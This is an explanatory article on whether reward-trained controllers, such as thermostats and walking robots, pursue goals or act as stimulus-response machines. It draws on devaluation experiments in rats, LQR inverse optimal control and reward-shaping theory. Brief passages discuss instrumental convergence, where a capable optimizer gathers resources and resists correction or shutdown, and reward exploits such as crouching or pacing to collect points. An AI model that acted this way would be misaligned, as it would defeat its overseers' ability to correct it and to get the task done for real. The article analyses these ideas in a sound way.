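# Reward-trained controllers as goal-directed agents or stimulus-response machines

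## How reward shapes a controller, and what it would mean for the controller to have a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, a formula scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. Engineers use it to train language models, game-playing programs, and controllers for walking robots and racing drones. A robot's controller usually learns in simulation, where falls do no damage, and engineers then copy the trained network onto a physical machine, a step they call sim-to-real. There the network turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second, but it receives no score and ordinarily no longer learns.

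One could describe such a robot as an agent with a goal, which aims to walk at the speed its operator asked for and picks movements that serve this aim. One could also describe it as a stimulus-response machine, a system whose inputs and internal state determine its actions without any evaluation of outcomes. Training maximized an explicit objective, which favors the first description, but no engineer installed anything on the robot that uses an objective, which favors the second. Which description is better depends on what training does with reward and on what "goal" means.

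### From reward to weights

Take a four-legged robot whose operator sets a forward speed with a joystick. Fifty times a second the controller receives an *observation* (joint angles, the tilt of the body, an estimate of current speed, the commanded speed) and returns an *action*, a set of commands for the motors. In simulation a *reward function* then scores the result. A simple one for this job is

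$$r = \exp\left(-4\,(v_{\text{cmd}} - v)^2\right)$$

where $v$ is the robot's actual speed and $v_{\text{cmd}}$ the commanded speed, both in meters per second. A perfect match earns 1 point per step. Walking half a meter per second too slowly earns 0.37, and standing still under a command of 1 meter per second earns 0.02.

The reward for a single step is a poor guide to good walking, since a lunge that matches the command now may end in a fall a second later. Training therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

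$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward two seconds away (100 steps) counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

Training adjusts the *policy*, $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$. Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, its adjustable numbers. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work in AI and neuroscience, defines the *value* of a policy as its expected discounted return from a given state. Many training methods add a second network, the *critic*, to estimate this value while the policy learns.

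The simplest rule for improving the policy, which textbooks call REINFORCE, runs the robot, notes what it did and what return followed, and changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size. The gradient term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the direction in weight space that would make the action just taken more probable under the same observation. The return sets how far to move in that direction.

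Consider a toy version with one weight, $w$. The observation is the speed shortfall $e = v_{\text{cmd}} - v$, and the policy draws a forward push from a normal distribution with mean $we$ and standard deviation 0.5. With $w = 2$ and a shortfall of 0.5, the average push is 1.0. If the policy draws a push of 1.4, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $w$ is $(1.4 - 1.0) \times 0.5 / 0.25 = 0.8$. If a return of 60 follows and the step size is 0.0005, the weight rises by 0.024, so the robot's average push at the same shortfall becomes 1.012. A return of 20 would have raised the weight by only 0.008.

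Both returns in this example increase the weight, which is inefficient because a return of 20 may be a bad result. The critic corrects for this by estimating the return to expect in that situation. If its estimate is 50, the algorithm multiplies by the difference, so 60 becomes +10 and 20 becomes −30, which makes the stronger push less likely. Subtracting such an estimate doesn't change the average direction of the update, because the probabilities of all possible actions always sum to 1, and so the gradients of their logarithms, weighted by those probabilities, sum to zero.

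The rule comes from a short calculation. Expected return is the sum, over every possible run of the robot, of the run's return $G$ times its probability $P$. Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the return of any given run, so only the probabilities need to be differentiated. Since $\nabla P = P \, \nabla \log P$, the gradient of expected return is the average of $G \, \nabla \log P$, which the algorithm can estimate by sampling runs. The simulator's physics also contributes factors to $P$, but these don't contain the weights, so they drop out of $\nabla \log P$. The algorithm never differentiates the reward formula, so a person could type in the scores by hand and training would work just as well, provided the scores matched.

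So reward enters training as a multiplier on weight changes, not as an input to the policy. Once engineers stop training, they have a *frozen policy*, which in the toy case is just the instruction "multiply the shortfall by $w$". They can delete the reward function and the critic without changing how the robot walks. An engineer could make reward an input by adding it as a sensor reading, but the update doesn't require this. Some AI safety researchers argue on these grounds that reward is not what a trained system optimizes, a claim that is more contentious for language models that can reason about their graders.

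After millions of these small changes, though, the weights are very different from those another reward function would have produced. The update also favors any weights that score well, whatever computation they carry out. The observation in the example contains both the commanded speed and an estimate of the actual speed, so a large network could in principle compute something like the reward internally and use it to compare actions. We can't tell from the training rule alone whether a particular network does this.

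### Three things called "the goal"

People who speak of a trained controller's goal may mean its *training reward*, the formula that scored its behavior while its weights were changing. For the robot, this is the exponential above. The training reward is a fact about the controller's history, so nothing that happens later changes it.

They may instead mean a *run-time objective*, a quantity that the controller evaluates during operation to choose between possible actions. A controller that has one is a run-time optimizer. A chess program that looks several moves ahead and scores the resulting positions is an example, but the toy policy isn't, because it only performs a single multiplication.

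Or they may mean a *predictive goal*, the goal that best predicts the controller's behavior when an observer attributes it to the controller, especially in untested situations. The blog post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* cites the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah for this idea and for an example of two tic-tac-toe players that shows how a predictive goal differs from a run-time objective. One player uses the rules of the game to search for the best move with the minimax algorithm, which assumes best play by the opponent. The other looks up its move in a giant table. Shah's intuition was that the searching player is more goal-driven, yet the two play identically, so "it is trying to win" predicts both equally well.

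They would differ if someone changed the rules, for example so that three in a row loses. The searching player would play differently as soon as it was given the new rule, but someone would have to rewrite the table.

For the speed-tracking robot, the three senses of "goal" can each give a different answer. Suppose the simulated floor always had the same grip, so that each leg rhythm always produced the same speed, and the network learned to produce the rhythm for each commanded speed. On ice, the legs would keep their rhythm while the body slowed down. The training reward was for matching speed, but "keep the rhythm that goes with this command" would be the better predictive goal, and the network might have no run-time objective at all.

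A commenter on the post argued that behavior can look purposeful without any search. The commenter cited OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II at a high level, and described goal-directedness as a smooth spectrum. Another example in the discussion was a maze-solver with a hard-coded rule to follow the right-hand wall. It reaches the exit of any simply connected maze without a model of mazes. Published definitions of agency disagree about how to treat such systems.

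### What depends on the answer

Much theorizing about advanced AI starts from the *rational-agent model*, which describes a system as having beliefs and preferences and choosing the action with the highest expected utility,

$$EU(a) = \sum_{x} P(x \mid a)\, U(x)$$

where $x$ ranges over outcomes, $P$ expresses the beliefs and $U$ the preferences. Economists use the same model for people and firms. Applied to a machine, it yields predictions about situations the machine has never been in: work out which action its utility function favors, and expect that one.

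The *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, a very capable system might care about nothing that humans find worthwhile and devote itself to, for example, counting grains of sand.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with many different final goals would pursue similar means. A robot whose goal is to deliver parcels and a robot whose goal is to map caves both do better if their batteries are charged and nobody switches them off. Together with orthogonality, this claim underlies much of the worry that a capable optimizer with an arbitrary goal would gather resources and resist correction.

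All three ideas concern systems with goals, so what they imply for a given controller depends on which sense of "goal" applies. The argument that a robot would guard its battery because a charged battery serves its goal requires a goal that somehow operates in the robot, and a reward formula that exists only on the training computer doesn't obviously qualify.

### The devaluation test

Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats. A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it expects the food and wants it, or because past food has strengthened a tendency to press whenever the lever is there. The rat behaves the same way in both cases as long as the food stays good. To tell them apart, psychologists use the *devaluation test*. They make the food worthless to the rat, then check whether its pressing changes before it has any new training with the lever.

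Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food, either sugar or grain pellets, and gave them the other type free. The fullest later description is in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019). After training, the experimenters removed the lever and paired one type of pellet with stomach illness until the rats refused to eat it. For the experimental group this was the food they had earned by pressing, and for the control group it was the free food. Both groups had therefore been ill and had come to refuse one of the foods. The experimenters then returned the lever, but pressing it no longer delivered any food.

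Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. Adams and Dickinson found this in both of their experiments, one with the two foods on separate days and one with the foods alternating within each session. Follow-up tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

It matters that the lever delivered no pellets during the test. If it had, a rat could have learned then that pressing now brings something nasty. Without pellets, the rat had to combine two facts it had learned separately, that pressing produces this pellet and that this pellet is bad. A stamped-in tendency to press contains nothing that would connect the two.

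With longer training, the result often reverses. Perez and Dickinson credit Adams with the first report, in 1982, that extensively trained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. In 1985, Dickinson proposed that two processes drive such behavior. *Goal-directed* action depends on knowing what the action brings about and on how much the animal currently values that outcome. A *habit* is an association between a situation and a response. This account of habit goes back to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that a good outcome strengthens the link between situation and response but has no further effect, because the animal retains no information about the outcome. The policy-gradient update closely resembles this. A good result makes an action more probable in a given situation, and the frozen policy need not keep any record of that result.

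How far an animal's behavior is goal-directed depends on the reward schedule as well as the amount of training. In a 1983 experiment that Perez and Dickinson describe, some rats trained on a ratio schedule, where every press has the same chance of producing food, and others on an interval schedule, where food becomes available again only after some time has passed. The experimenters matched the chance of food per press across the groups. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio group. That group still pressed at about the same rate as the interval group, which suggests that a habit and a goal-directed process had each added to its earlier rate.

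Recent evidence is mixed across species. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained mice on the same interval schedule for either two or seven days, then let them fill up on either the flavor they had been earning or a different one. In a ten-minute test without rewards, the briefly trained mice pressed less after filling up on the earned flavor. The overtrained mice pressed equally in both cases, but their sensitivity to which flavor they had eaten returned when the experimenters inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier work had tied to habit.

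The shift has been much harder to produce in people. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) trained 107 students on a key-press task for either one day or three days, then devalued an outcome by changing it from a monetary gain to a loss. Most participants adjusted their behavior, and the extra training made no difference. Those who carried on as before tended to be people on whom the devaluation had not worked well, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions. The paper also reanalyzed two earlier studies that used food and found the same relationship. A person who still wants the food, or thinks the task is to collect it, may appear to act from habit while pursuing a goal.

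### From habits to model-free learning

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) brought psychology's distinction into computational work in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, where they matched it to a division among reinforcement-learning algorithms. A *model-based* algorithm has an internal model of what each action leads to, and can search through the consequences when it has to decide. A *model-free* algorithm learns from experience without such a model. The version Daw and colleagues used stores one number for each action in each situation, a running estimate of how much reward follows. According to Carvalho and colleagues, stored numbers are quick to consult, but if a route closes or an outcome loses its value, many of them go out of date together and need relearning, while a model needs only a local correction.

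Devaluation fits this division. A search through "press, pellet, eat" reaches a last step that is now worthless, so pressing gets a low score. The stored number for pressing contains no information about pellets, so it stays high. Daw and colleagues added an account of when each system controls behavior, in which the brain relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain. Search makes better use of scarce experience, so the brain relies on it early in training. But each extra step of search adds error, so for actions far from the reward, the stored number eventually becomes the less uncertain estimate. Their simulations reproduced the effect of overtraining on lever presses and two exceptions from the animal work. Entering the food magazine, the last step before eating, stays sensitive to devaluation after long training, and so do responses in tasks with two actions and two different foods.

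AI researchers still use this pairing. In *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (2026), Bao, Yang and colleagues built simulated characters with one component for each kind of control. The goal-directed component uses a language model to predict the result of each candidate action and scores the prediction against the character's current goal, which makes it a run-time optimizer. The habitual component retrieves actions from a store of cue-and-action pairs, each with a strength.

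That habitual component stores no estimate of reward, though, which weakens its match with model-free learning. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) points out that a habit in the classic sense links a cue to a response, while the usual model-free learner links a cue to stored reward values. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* goes further and treats the two as having little in common, because model-free learning depends entirely on the value of outcomes and habits are supposed to be independent of it.

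*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for this objection. It reanalyzed seven datasets with 594 participants. In the main task, people learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of two to six pictures. A model-free learner should become less likely to repeat a mistake each time it makes one. People did avoid their past mistakes when there were few pictures, but in most of the datasets they showed no sign of doing so when there were six. The best-fitting model combined a fast but limited working memory with a slow process that strengthened the link between a picture and a key every time the person pressed that key, whether or not it was correct. The slow process performs at chance on its own, but when working memory steers choices toward correct answers, it learns good behavior by repetition and ends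 up looking like reinforcement learning.

Collins does not rule out that value learning also occurs and would show up in other tasks. Morris and Cushman, in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, report evidence from a different task that people do use model-free learning, alongside planning over whole sequences of actions, and conclude that "habit" probably covers several strategies. It therefore looks doubtful that habit in people is the same thing as model-free learning. The devaluation test still works, because neither a cue-response link nor a stored value specifies what the outcome is.

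A policy trained by the update above fits neither account exactly. Reward drives its learning, unlike that of the slow process in Collins's model. But the frozen policy needs no stored values once the critic is gone, which makes it closer to Thorndike's stamped-in response than to the cache that Daw and his coauthors described. The term "model-free" describes only how the network learned, not what it computes.

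An informative devaluation test on a robot has to change what an outcome is worth, convey that change to the controller through some input, and do so in a combination that training never included. The sick rat learns that sugar is bad by eating it away from the lever. If an engineer rewrites the reward function on a training computer after the robot has shipped, the robot receives no information about the change, so its continued walking doesn't show whether it has a goal. A change in behavior can also be uninformative. The robot slows down immediately when the operator lowers the commanded speed, but training covered thousands of different commands, so a fixed mapping from command to movement would slow it down just as promptly.

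## A linear regulator: an objective solved in advance and reduced to one number

It is hard to check what training has left in the weights of a walking robot's controller. The *linear-quadratic regulator*, from control theory, is small enough to check completely. It controls a system that responds linearly to its inputs, and it minimizes the sum of squared errors and squared effort.

Let $x$ be how many degrees a room is above its target temperature, and let $u$ be the change that a heating and cooling unit makes over the next hour. Then

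$$x_{\text{next}} = x + u, \qquad \text{cost} = \sum_t \left(x_t^2 + r\,u_t^2\right)$$

where $r$ is the price of energy relative to discomfort, at first 1. A cost is a negative reward, so minimizing this sum is the same as maximizing a return with no discounting.

### Solving the problem once

Doubling the initial error doubles every push in the best plan and quadruples the total cost. The lowest achievable cost from $x$ must therefore have the form $p\,x^2$ for some number $p$. After one push the room is at $x + u$, and the best remaining cost is $p(x+u)^2$, so

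$$p\,x^2 = \min_u \left[x^2 + r\,u^2 + p\,(x+u)^2\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $ru + p(x+u) = 0$, or

$$u = -\frac{p}{r+p}\,x$$

Substituting this into the equation for $p$ gives $p = 1 + rp/(r+p)$, which simplifies to $p^2 - p - r = 0$. With $r = 1$, the positive root is $p = 1.618$, and the *gain*, the number that multiplies the error, is $1.618/2.618 = 0.618$.

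The finished controller is $u = -0.618x$. If the room is 4 degrees too warm, it cools by 2.47 degrees. The error falls to 1.53 degrees, then to 0.58 an hour later. No controller, however complex, achieves a lower total cost. Yet this one only multiplies $x$ by a constant. The squares, the price, the sum over future hours and the prediction $x + u$ are used only in the derivation.

Trial and error would lead to nearly the same number. If engineers trained the one-weight policy from the earlier example on this problem, with the negative of the cost as its reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the best weight would be 0.615.

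Another controller could keep $r$ and the equation for the room in memory and solve the problem again every hour. It could start from $p = 1$ and repeatedly compute $1 + rp/(r+p)$, which gives 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and soon 1.618, before choosing its push. This controller is a run-time optimizer, and its pushes match those of the frozen controller as long as nothing changes. Engineers use a related but more elaborate method, model predictive control, which plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a real drone.

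### A new price and a reversed actuator

Suppose energy becomes ten times as expensive, so that $r = 10$. The equation becomes $p^2 - p - 10 = 0$, with $p = 3.70$, and the best gain falls to $3.70/13.70 = 0.270$. A controller that solves the problem again lets discomfort last longer, and its objective totals $3.70x^2$.

The frozen controller still uses 0.618. Its first hour costs $x^2 + 10 \times (0.618x)^2 = 4.82x^2$. Each hour leaves 38.2% of the error, and so 14.6% of the squared error, which makes the total

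$$\frac{4.82}{1 - 0.146}\,x^2 = 5.64x^2$$

That is about 52% more than necessary. Dropping $x^2$ from the cost, so that the temperature no longer matters, is a closer parallel to the rat with the sickening pellets. The best plan is then to do nothing, but the frozen controller keeps heating and cooling as before.

The failure is worse if an electrician swaps the heating and cooling wires, so that the next error is $x - u$. When the room is too warm, the controller still applies $u = -0.618x$, which now heats the room, and the error becomes $x + 0.618x = 1.618x$. A room that starts 4 degrees too warm is 6.5 degrees too warm after one hour, 10.5 after two and 16.9 after three. The best response under the new wiring is $u = +0.618x$, which meets the objective as well as the original controller did with the original wiring.

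A run-time optimizer avoids these losses only if its stored price or equation is updated to match the change. If the equation still has $x + u$ after the wires are reversed, the optimizer computes $-0.618x$ every hour and overheats the room as badly as the frozen controller does. For the optimizer, correcting the stored price or equation is enough to produce the right behavior. An engineer could also repair the frozen controller by changing one number, from 0.618 to 0.270, but would first have to solve for the new value.

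### Many costs behind one gain

Someone who finds the device without its documentation might try to infer the objective from the gain. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed this as the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find all the cost functions for which a given control law is optimal.

Many cost functions give the thermostat the same gain of 0.618. For example, $2x^2 + 2u^2$ gives $p = 3.236$ and a gain of $3.236/(2 + 3.236) = 0.618$. Doubling every term doubles the cost of every plan, so the best plan stays the same.

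A less obvious example is

$$x^2 + 2u^2 + 2xu$$

This cost is the original cost plus the change in $x^2$ over the hour, $(x+u)^2 - x^2 = 2xu + u^2$. It also equals $(x+u)^2 + u^2$, which counts discomfort at the end of each hour instead of the beginning. Over a whole run that settles at the target, the two total costs differ only by the initial $x^2$, which no push can change. The lowest cost is therefore $0.618x^2$ instead of $1.618x^2$, with the same gain. Adding any positive multiple of the change in $x^2$ doesn't change the best controller, so there are infinitely many rival costs.

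Reinforcement learning has a general version of this trick, *potential-based reward shaping*. Engineers often add extra rewards to guide a learner that would otherwise rarely find success. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that such an addition preserves the optimal policy if it has the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after a step and $\Phi$ is any function of the state, the "potential". In the discounted sum over a run, the $\Phi$ of each intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only $-\Phi$ of the first state survives, which the learner can't influence. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other addition may make the learner's best policy a poor one for the original task, unless one assumes more about the environment. For example,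 a robot that earns a point for each step toward a door and loses nothing for stepping back can collect points forever by pacing.

Shaping is convenient for engineers because the learned behavior doesn't depend on the choice of potential. For the same reason, an observer can't recover the potential from the behavior. This matters for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer a reward function from observed actions, because many reward functions fit the same behavior. A constant reward fits any behavior, since it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem "degeneracy" and proposed heuristics for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones.

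Under the standard model, richer data does not solve this. An agent that mixes its actions, taking better ones more often, reveals how much better the best action is than the others, while one that always takes its best action reveals only which action that is. The standard model makes the probability of each action proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Adding $\Phi(s)$ to the value of every action in a state multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same.

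*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) sets out the resulting theorem, which goes back to economists' work on choice in 2002. In a fixed, known environment with a known discount factor, two rewards produce the same behavior exactly when they differ by a potential term. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains by counting how much of the reward the policy leaves undetermined. With 100 states and 5 actions, a reward function has 500 numbers, but the policy supplies only 400 independent ones because the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1. This leaves 100 numbers free, one for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result from finite lists of states and actions to general spaces, including continuous ones such as a robot's joint angles and motor commands.

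### A second environment

Economists close the gap by assuming some of the payoffs. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, which Kang uses as an example, the analyst specifies the payoff of replacement, and the behavior then determines the other payoffs. A second environment can also close the gap. Cao and colleagues proved that if two agents optimize the same reward under different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

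The thermostat shows why. The table gives the best push under the two costs that were indistinguishable before.

| Condition | Cost $x^2 + u^2$ | Cost $x^2 + 2u^2 + 2xu$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | $-0.618x$ | $-0.618x$ |
| Each hour counts half as much as the one before | $-0.414x$ | $-0.562x$ |
| Reversed wires | $+0.618x$ | $+0.434x$ |

The extra terms equaled the change in $x^2$ only because the next error was $x + u$. Reversing the wires breaks that equality, so the terms no longer cancel. Discounting also keeps them from canceling, because a shaping term then needs the factor $\gamma$.

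This method needs a system that solves each new problem, or a separately trained controller for each environment. A frozen controller moved to a second environment keeps the same policy. If an observer still treats it as an optimizer in both environments, the theorem implies that the only reward that fits its behavior, apart from added constants, is proportional to $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. This reward is higher for actions the controller was already more likely to take. For a thermostat whose pushes have a little random noise around $-0.618x$, it is a negative multiple of $(u + 0.618x)^2$, so the inferred goal only describes the stimulus-response rule.

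### Optimal for something

The same cost, $(u + 0.618x)^2$, is a problem for the view that a system is goal-directed if it is optimal for some objective. The frozen controller's cost is zero every hour, even while the reversed wires are overheating the room. A similar cost exists for any rule. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear system with memoryless feedback is optimal for a quadratic cost, provided the cost may include a product of state and control.

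Calling a controller optimal is informative only if the allowed objectives are restricted. Among costs of the form $x^2 + ru^2$, each gain $k$ corresponds to exactly one energy price, $r = (1-k)/k^2$. The formula correctly gives 1 for the original gain. A gain of 1.2 would overshoot the target each hour and still settle, but its price is −0.14, as if the household earned money by running the heater, so no sensible energy price would make that controller optimal.

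Kalman's own result is of this restricted kind. For a single control variable, a stable linear controller is optimal for a quadratic cost exactly when its "return difference" has a magnitude of at least 1 at every frequency. An engineer measures the return difference by cutting the feedback loop, sending a signal in at the cut and subtracting what comes back. In a version of the thermostat that adjusts continuously, the return difference at frequency $\omega$ is $1 + k/(i\omega)$. Its magnitude is above 1 for every positive gain $k$, including 1.2, so all positive gains meet the condition. The condition is stricter for the hourly version because the controller can't correct an overshoot until the hour is over.

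A restricted cost can also be useful for prediction even if it isn't the true one. In *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026) proved that a linear controller with $n$ state variables and $m$ inputs can determine at most $mn$ parameters of its cost. They then simulated a controller with two state variables and one input that planned ten steps ahead and replanned at every step. Its cost had three unknown parameters, so its behavior could not determine all of them. They inferred a cost from eight observed actions and, for comparison, fitted a fixed gain to the same actions.

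When the controller planned only four steps ahead, and then two, solving the problem again with the inferred cost predicted its actions on 1,000 new states with average errors of 0.16 and 0.38. The fitted gain had errors of 0.70 and 1.86. The inferred cost differed slightly from the true one, but it predicted the actions better because the controller was solving a problem at each step. If the controller had kept using its ten-step gain, the fitted gain would have been exactly right, and solving again for a shorter horizon would have introduced errors.

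### From one gain to a network

Part of this example applies directly to neural networks. Song and Scaramuzza (2024), in *Agile Robotics*, compare control methods by which variables they optimize. Model predictive control optimizes the upcoming actions and states, so the optimization has to run while the robot moves, whereas policy search optimizes the network's weights, so the optimization can finish before the robot moves. Training can therefore use an objective to produce a network that then runs without it, just as the derivation above used an objective to produce the number 0.618.

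A large network, unlike a single multiplication, also has room to compare outcomes internally. Suppose engineers give one the energy price as an extra input and train it on prices between 1 and 10. The ideal gain as a function of price is

$$k(r) = \frac{2}{1 + \sqrt{1 + 4r}}$$

The network could learn an approximation to this curve. It would then respond to a price rise at once, without comparing any pushes. Its successive layers could instead repeat the calculation $1 + rp/(r+p)$, solving the problem afresh each hour. Both networks would use a gain of 0.618 at a price of 1 and 0.270 at a price of 10, so training would score them equally. They might differ at a price of 20, where the best gain is 0.2. The network that solves the problem would come close to that gain if it had enough layers. The fitted curve could be far off, though it might also be accurate.

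A network with memory of recent temperatures and pushes could also learn to reverse the sign of its output whenever an attempt to cool the room is followed by warming. That rule would correct for the swapped wires without evaluating any cost, so a controller's recovery from damage is not enough to show that it has a run-time objective.

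## Walking robots: what the reward contained and what runs on the robot

The network that controls a walking robot has hundreds of thousands of weights, so nobody can work out its rule by reading it, as one can with the thermostat. But engineers publish reward functions and lists of inputs, so one can check which parts of the objective reach the robot.

### Fifteen minutes of training

In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking controllers for two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, on a single graphics card. Their reward function has fewer than ten terms, while older ones for humanoids often had more than 20. The simulated robot earns points for matching the commanded velocity and turning rate, for lifting its feet to a suitable height and for every step it stays upright. It loses points for extreme joint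 positions, badly placed feet, a leaning torso and abrupt changes in its motor commands. A run ends if anything other than a foot touches the ground.

The penalties start small and grow as the simulated robots stay up for longer. The finished controller was therefore trained on a sequence of reward formulas, which penalized a clumsy gait much less early in training than later.

The learning algorithms, FastSAC and FastTD3, use reward less directly than the REINFORCE rule does. Their critic takes an observation and an action and estimates the return that would follow. The algorithm then changes the policy's weights to move its action in the direction that raises this estimate. After enough updates, a single pass through the policy produces roughly the action that a search over the critic's estimates would have found. Engineers normally install only the policy on the robot. If they kept the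 critic and ran that search on the robot at every step, the controller would be a run-time optimizer.

No simulator matches a real robot exactly. The usual remedy is *domain randomization*, which gives each simulated robot slightly different physics. Training maximizes the average return over these variants, and engineers hope that the real robot falls within their range. Seo and colleagues varied friction, mass, motor gains and the delay before a command takes effect. They also pushed the robots every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in the hardest setting. They changed the commanded velocity every 10 seconds and set a fifth of the commands to zero so that the robots would learn to stand still.

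If a policy then fails on the real robot, engineers correct the simulation and train again, which is why a 15-minute run is useful to them. A real fall changes the controller only through this process.

### Nineteen reward terms and fifty inputs

*SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its reward and controller in enough detail to compare them item by item. Its method, SWAQ, trains robots to climb stairs without cameras or any other direct measurement of the terrain. In simulation, 4,096 robots practiced in parallel for 6,000 rounds of 24 time steps each. At 50 time steps a second, this is a combined total of about 137 days of walking, simulated in just under three hours.

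The reward has 19 terms. The table shows five of them, with the related information that the robot's network receives.

| Reward term | Weight | Related input on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the commanded forward and sideways velocity | +5 | The command, but not the actual velocity |
| Matching the commanded turning rate | +5 | The command and the measured turning rate |
| Early end of a run | −200 | Tilt, but no signal that a run has ended |
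| Wrong foot height over the terrain | −200 | Joint angles, but not the terrain height |
| Squared joint torque | −0.00001 | Neither torque nor the weight |

The weights are hard to compare directly because the terms have different units. If thirteen joints each exert 50 newton-meters, their squared torques add up to 32,500, so even the tiny torque weight subtracts about a third of a point per time step. Perfect tracking earns 10 points per time step if both tracking terms peak at 1, as they do in the four-legged robot's formula. A fall then loses the robot as many points as it would earn in 20 time steps (0.4 seconds) of perfect walking, plus all the points it would have earned in the rest of the run.

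At each step, the humanoid's network receives 50 numbers: the body's turning rates (3), the direction of gravity relative to the body (3), the commanded velocity and turning rate (3), the angles and speeds of 13 joints (26), the network's own previous output (13) and a clock signal for the gait (2). The network then outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple conventional controller converts these targets into torques.

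The critic remains on the training computer, along with a *decoder*, an extra network that predicted the robot's next state and the surrounding terrain from the policy's internal activity. Pan and colleagues used the decoder's errors as a second training signal, to make the policy retain information about the ground. Removing the decoder reduces the policy from about 575,000 weights to 482,000.

### Changing the objective after training

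The robot contains part of its objective. The commanded velocity appears in the reward and is also an input to the controller, so an operator can change that part of the objective at any moment and the robot responds at once.

But the command is only a few numbers, and a network trained to avoid the commanded velocity would receive the same ones. This robot matches the velocity because of how its weights turn those numbers into movement.

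The penalty weights aren't inputs to the network. Suppose the owner decides that motor wear matters a hundred times more and changes the torque weight from −0.00001 to −0.001. Retraining would probably produce a gentler gait, but the robot already in the field would walk as before, just as the frozen thermostat kept its gain after the price of energy rose. The torque weight had one value throughout training, so the network couldn't learn how its movements should depend on it. Some researchers do train policies that take a description of the reward as an input.

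Falling is the closest parallel to the rat's pellets. If engineers wrapped the robot in foam so that falls did no harm, a system that had avoided falls because of the harm could now take more risks on the stairs, provided it had this information. SWAQ's network has no input that could convey it, so a devaluation test on it for falls would be uninformative.

The network may still compute one of the quantities used to calculate the reward. To correct its speed, a controller needs something like the difference between the commanded and actual speed. But it can use this difference to adjust the next step without scoring anything, as the thermostat does with its temperature error.

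### Why the reward needs so many penalties

The tracking terms alone give the same reward to any movement that produces the commanded velocity, whether it is a steady walk or a shuffle that would soon wear out a real robot's feet.

Jia, Roche and How (2026), in *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion*, ran into a mild version of this problem. Several of their policies walked in simulation but crouched or rocked forward and backward on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The basic training objective barely penalized a low body until its height neared 17 centimeters. At 20 centimeters, the penalty was about 0.015. For a later controller, named Full, the team added a penalty of 40 times the squared distance, in meters, from a height of 28 centimeters. This raised the total height penalty at 20 centimeters to about 0.27.

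Jia and colleagues also added penalties for tilting, for slipping feet and for legs that rarely touched the ground. At a commanded speed of 1 meter per second, the controller called Full drew 249 watts from the battery. A second controller, trained without the height and tilt penalties, drew 459 watts and walked slightly slower. The two controllers differed in other training settings as well, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of these penalties. The researchers also changed the simulated physics before the hardware tests, which makes it hard to tell how much of the crouching came from a loosely specified reward and how much from an inaccurate simulator.

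An algorithm that moves the policy toward actions with high estimated returns can also move it toward actions whose returns the critic has overestimated. *FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general hazard for robots with many joints. They have so many possible actions that the critic learns from only a small fraction of them and may greatly overestimate the return from the rest.

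Many of SWAQ's penalties, such as those for stumbling, sliding feet, hard landings and jerky commands, rule out ways of walking that would satisfy the tracking terms but damage the robot. Seo and colleagues got robust walking with far fewer penalties, so a long list isn't always necessary.

The search for high scores ends with training, so such exploits are not evidence that the robot is seeking reward. A frozen policy that learned to crouch will keep crouching on the real robot even if crouching is no longer rewarded there, and it won't search for a new exploit.

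### Adaptation without new weights

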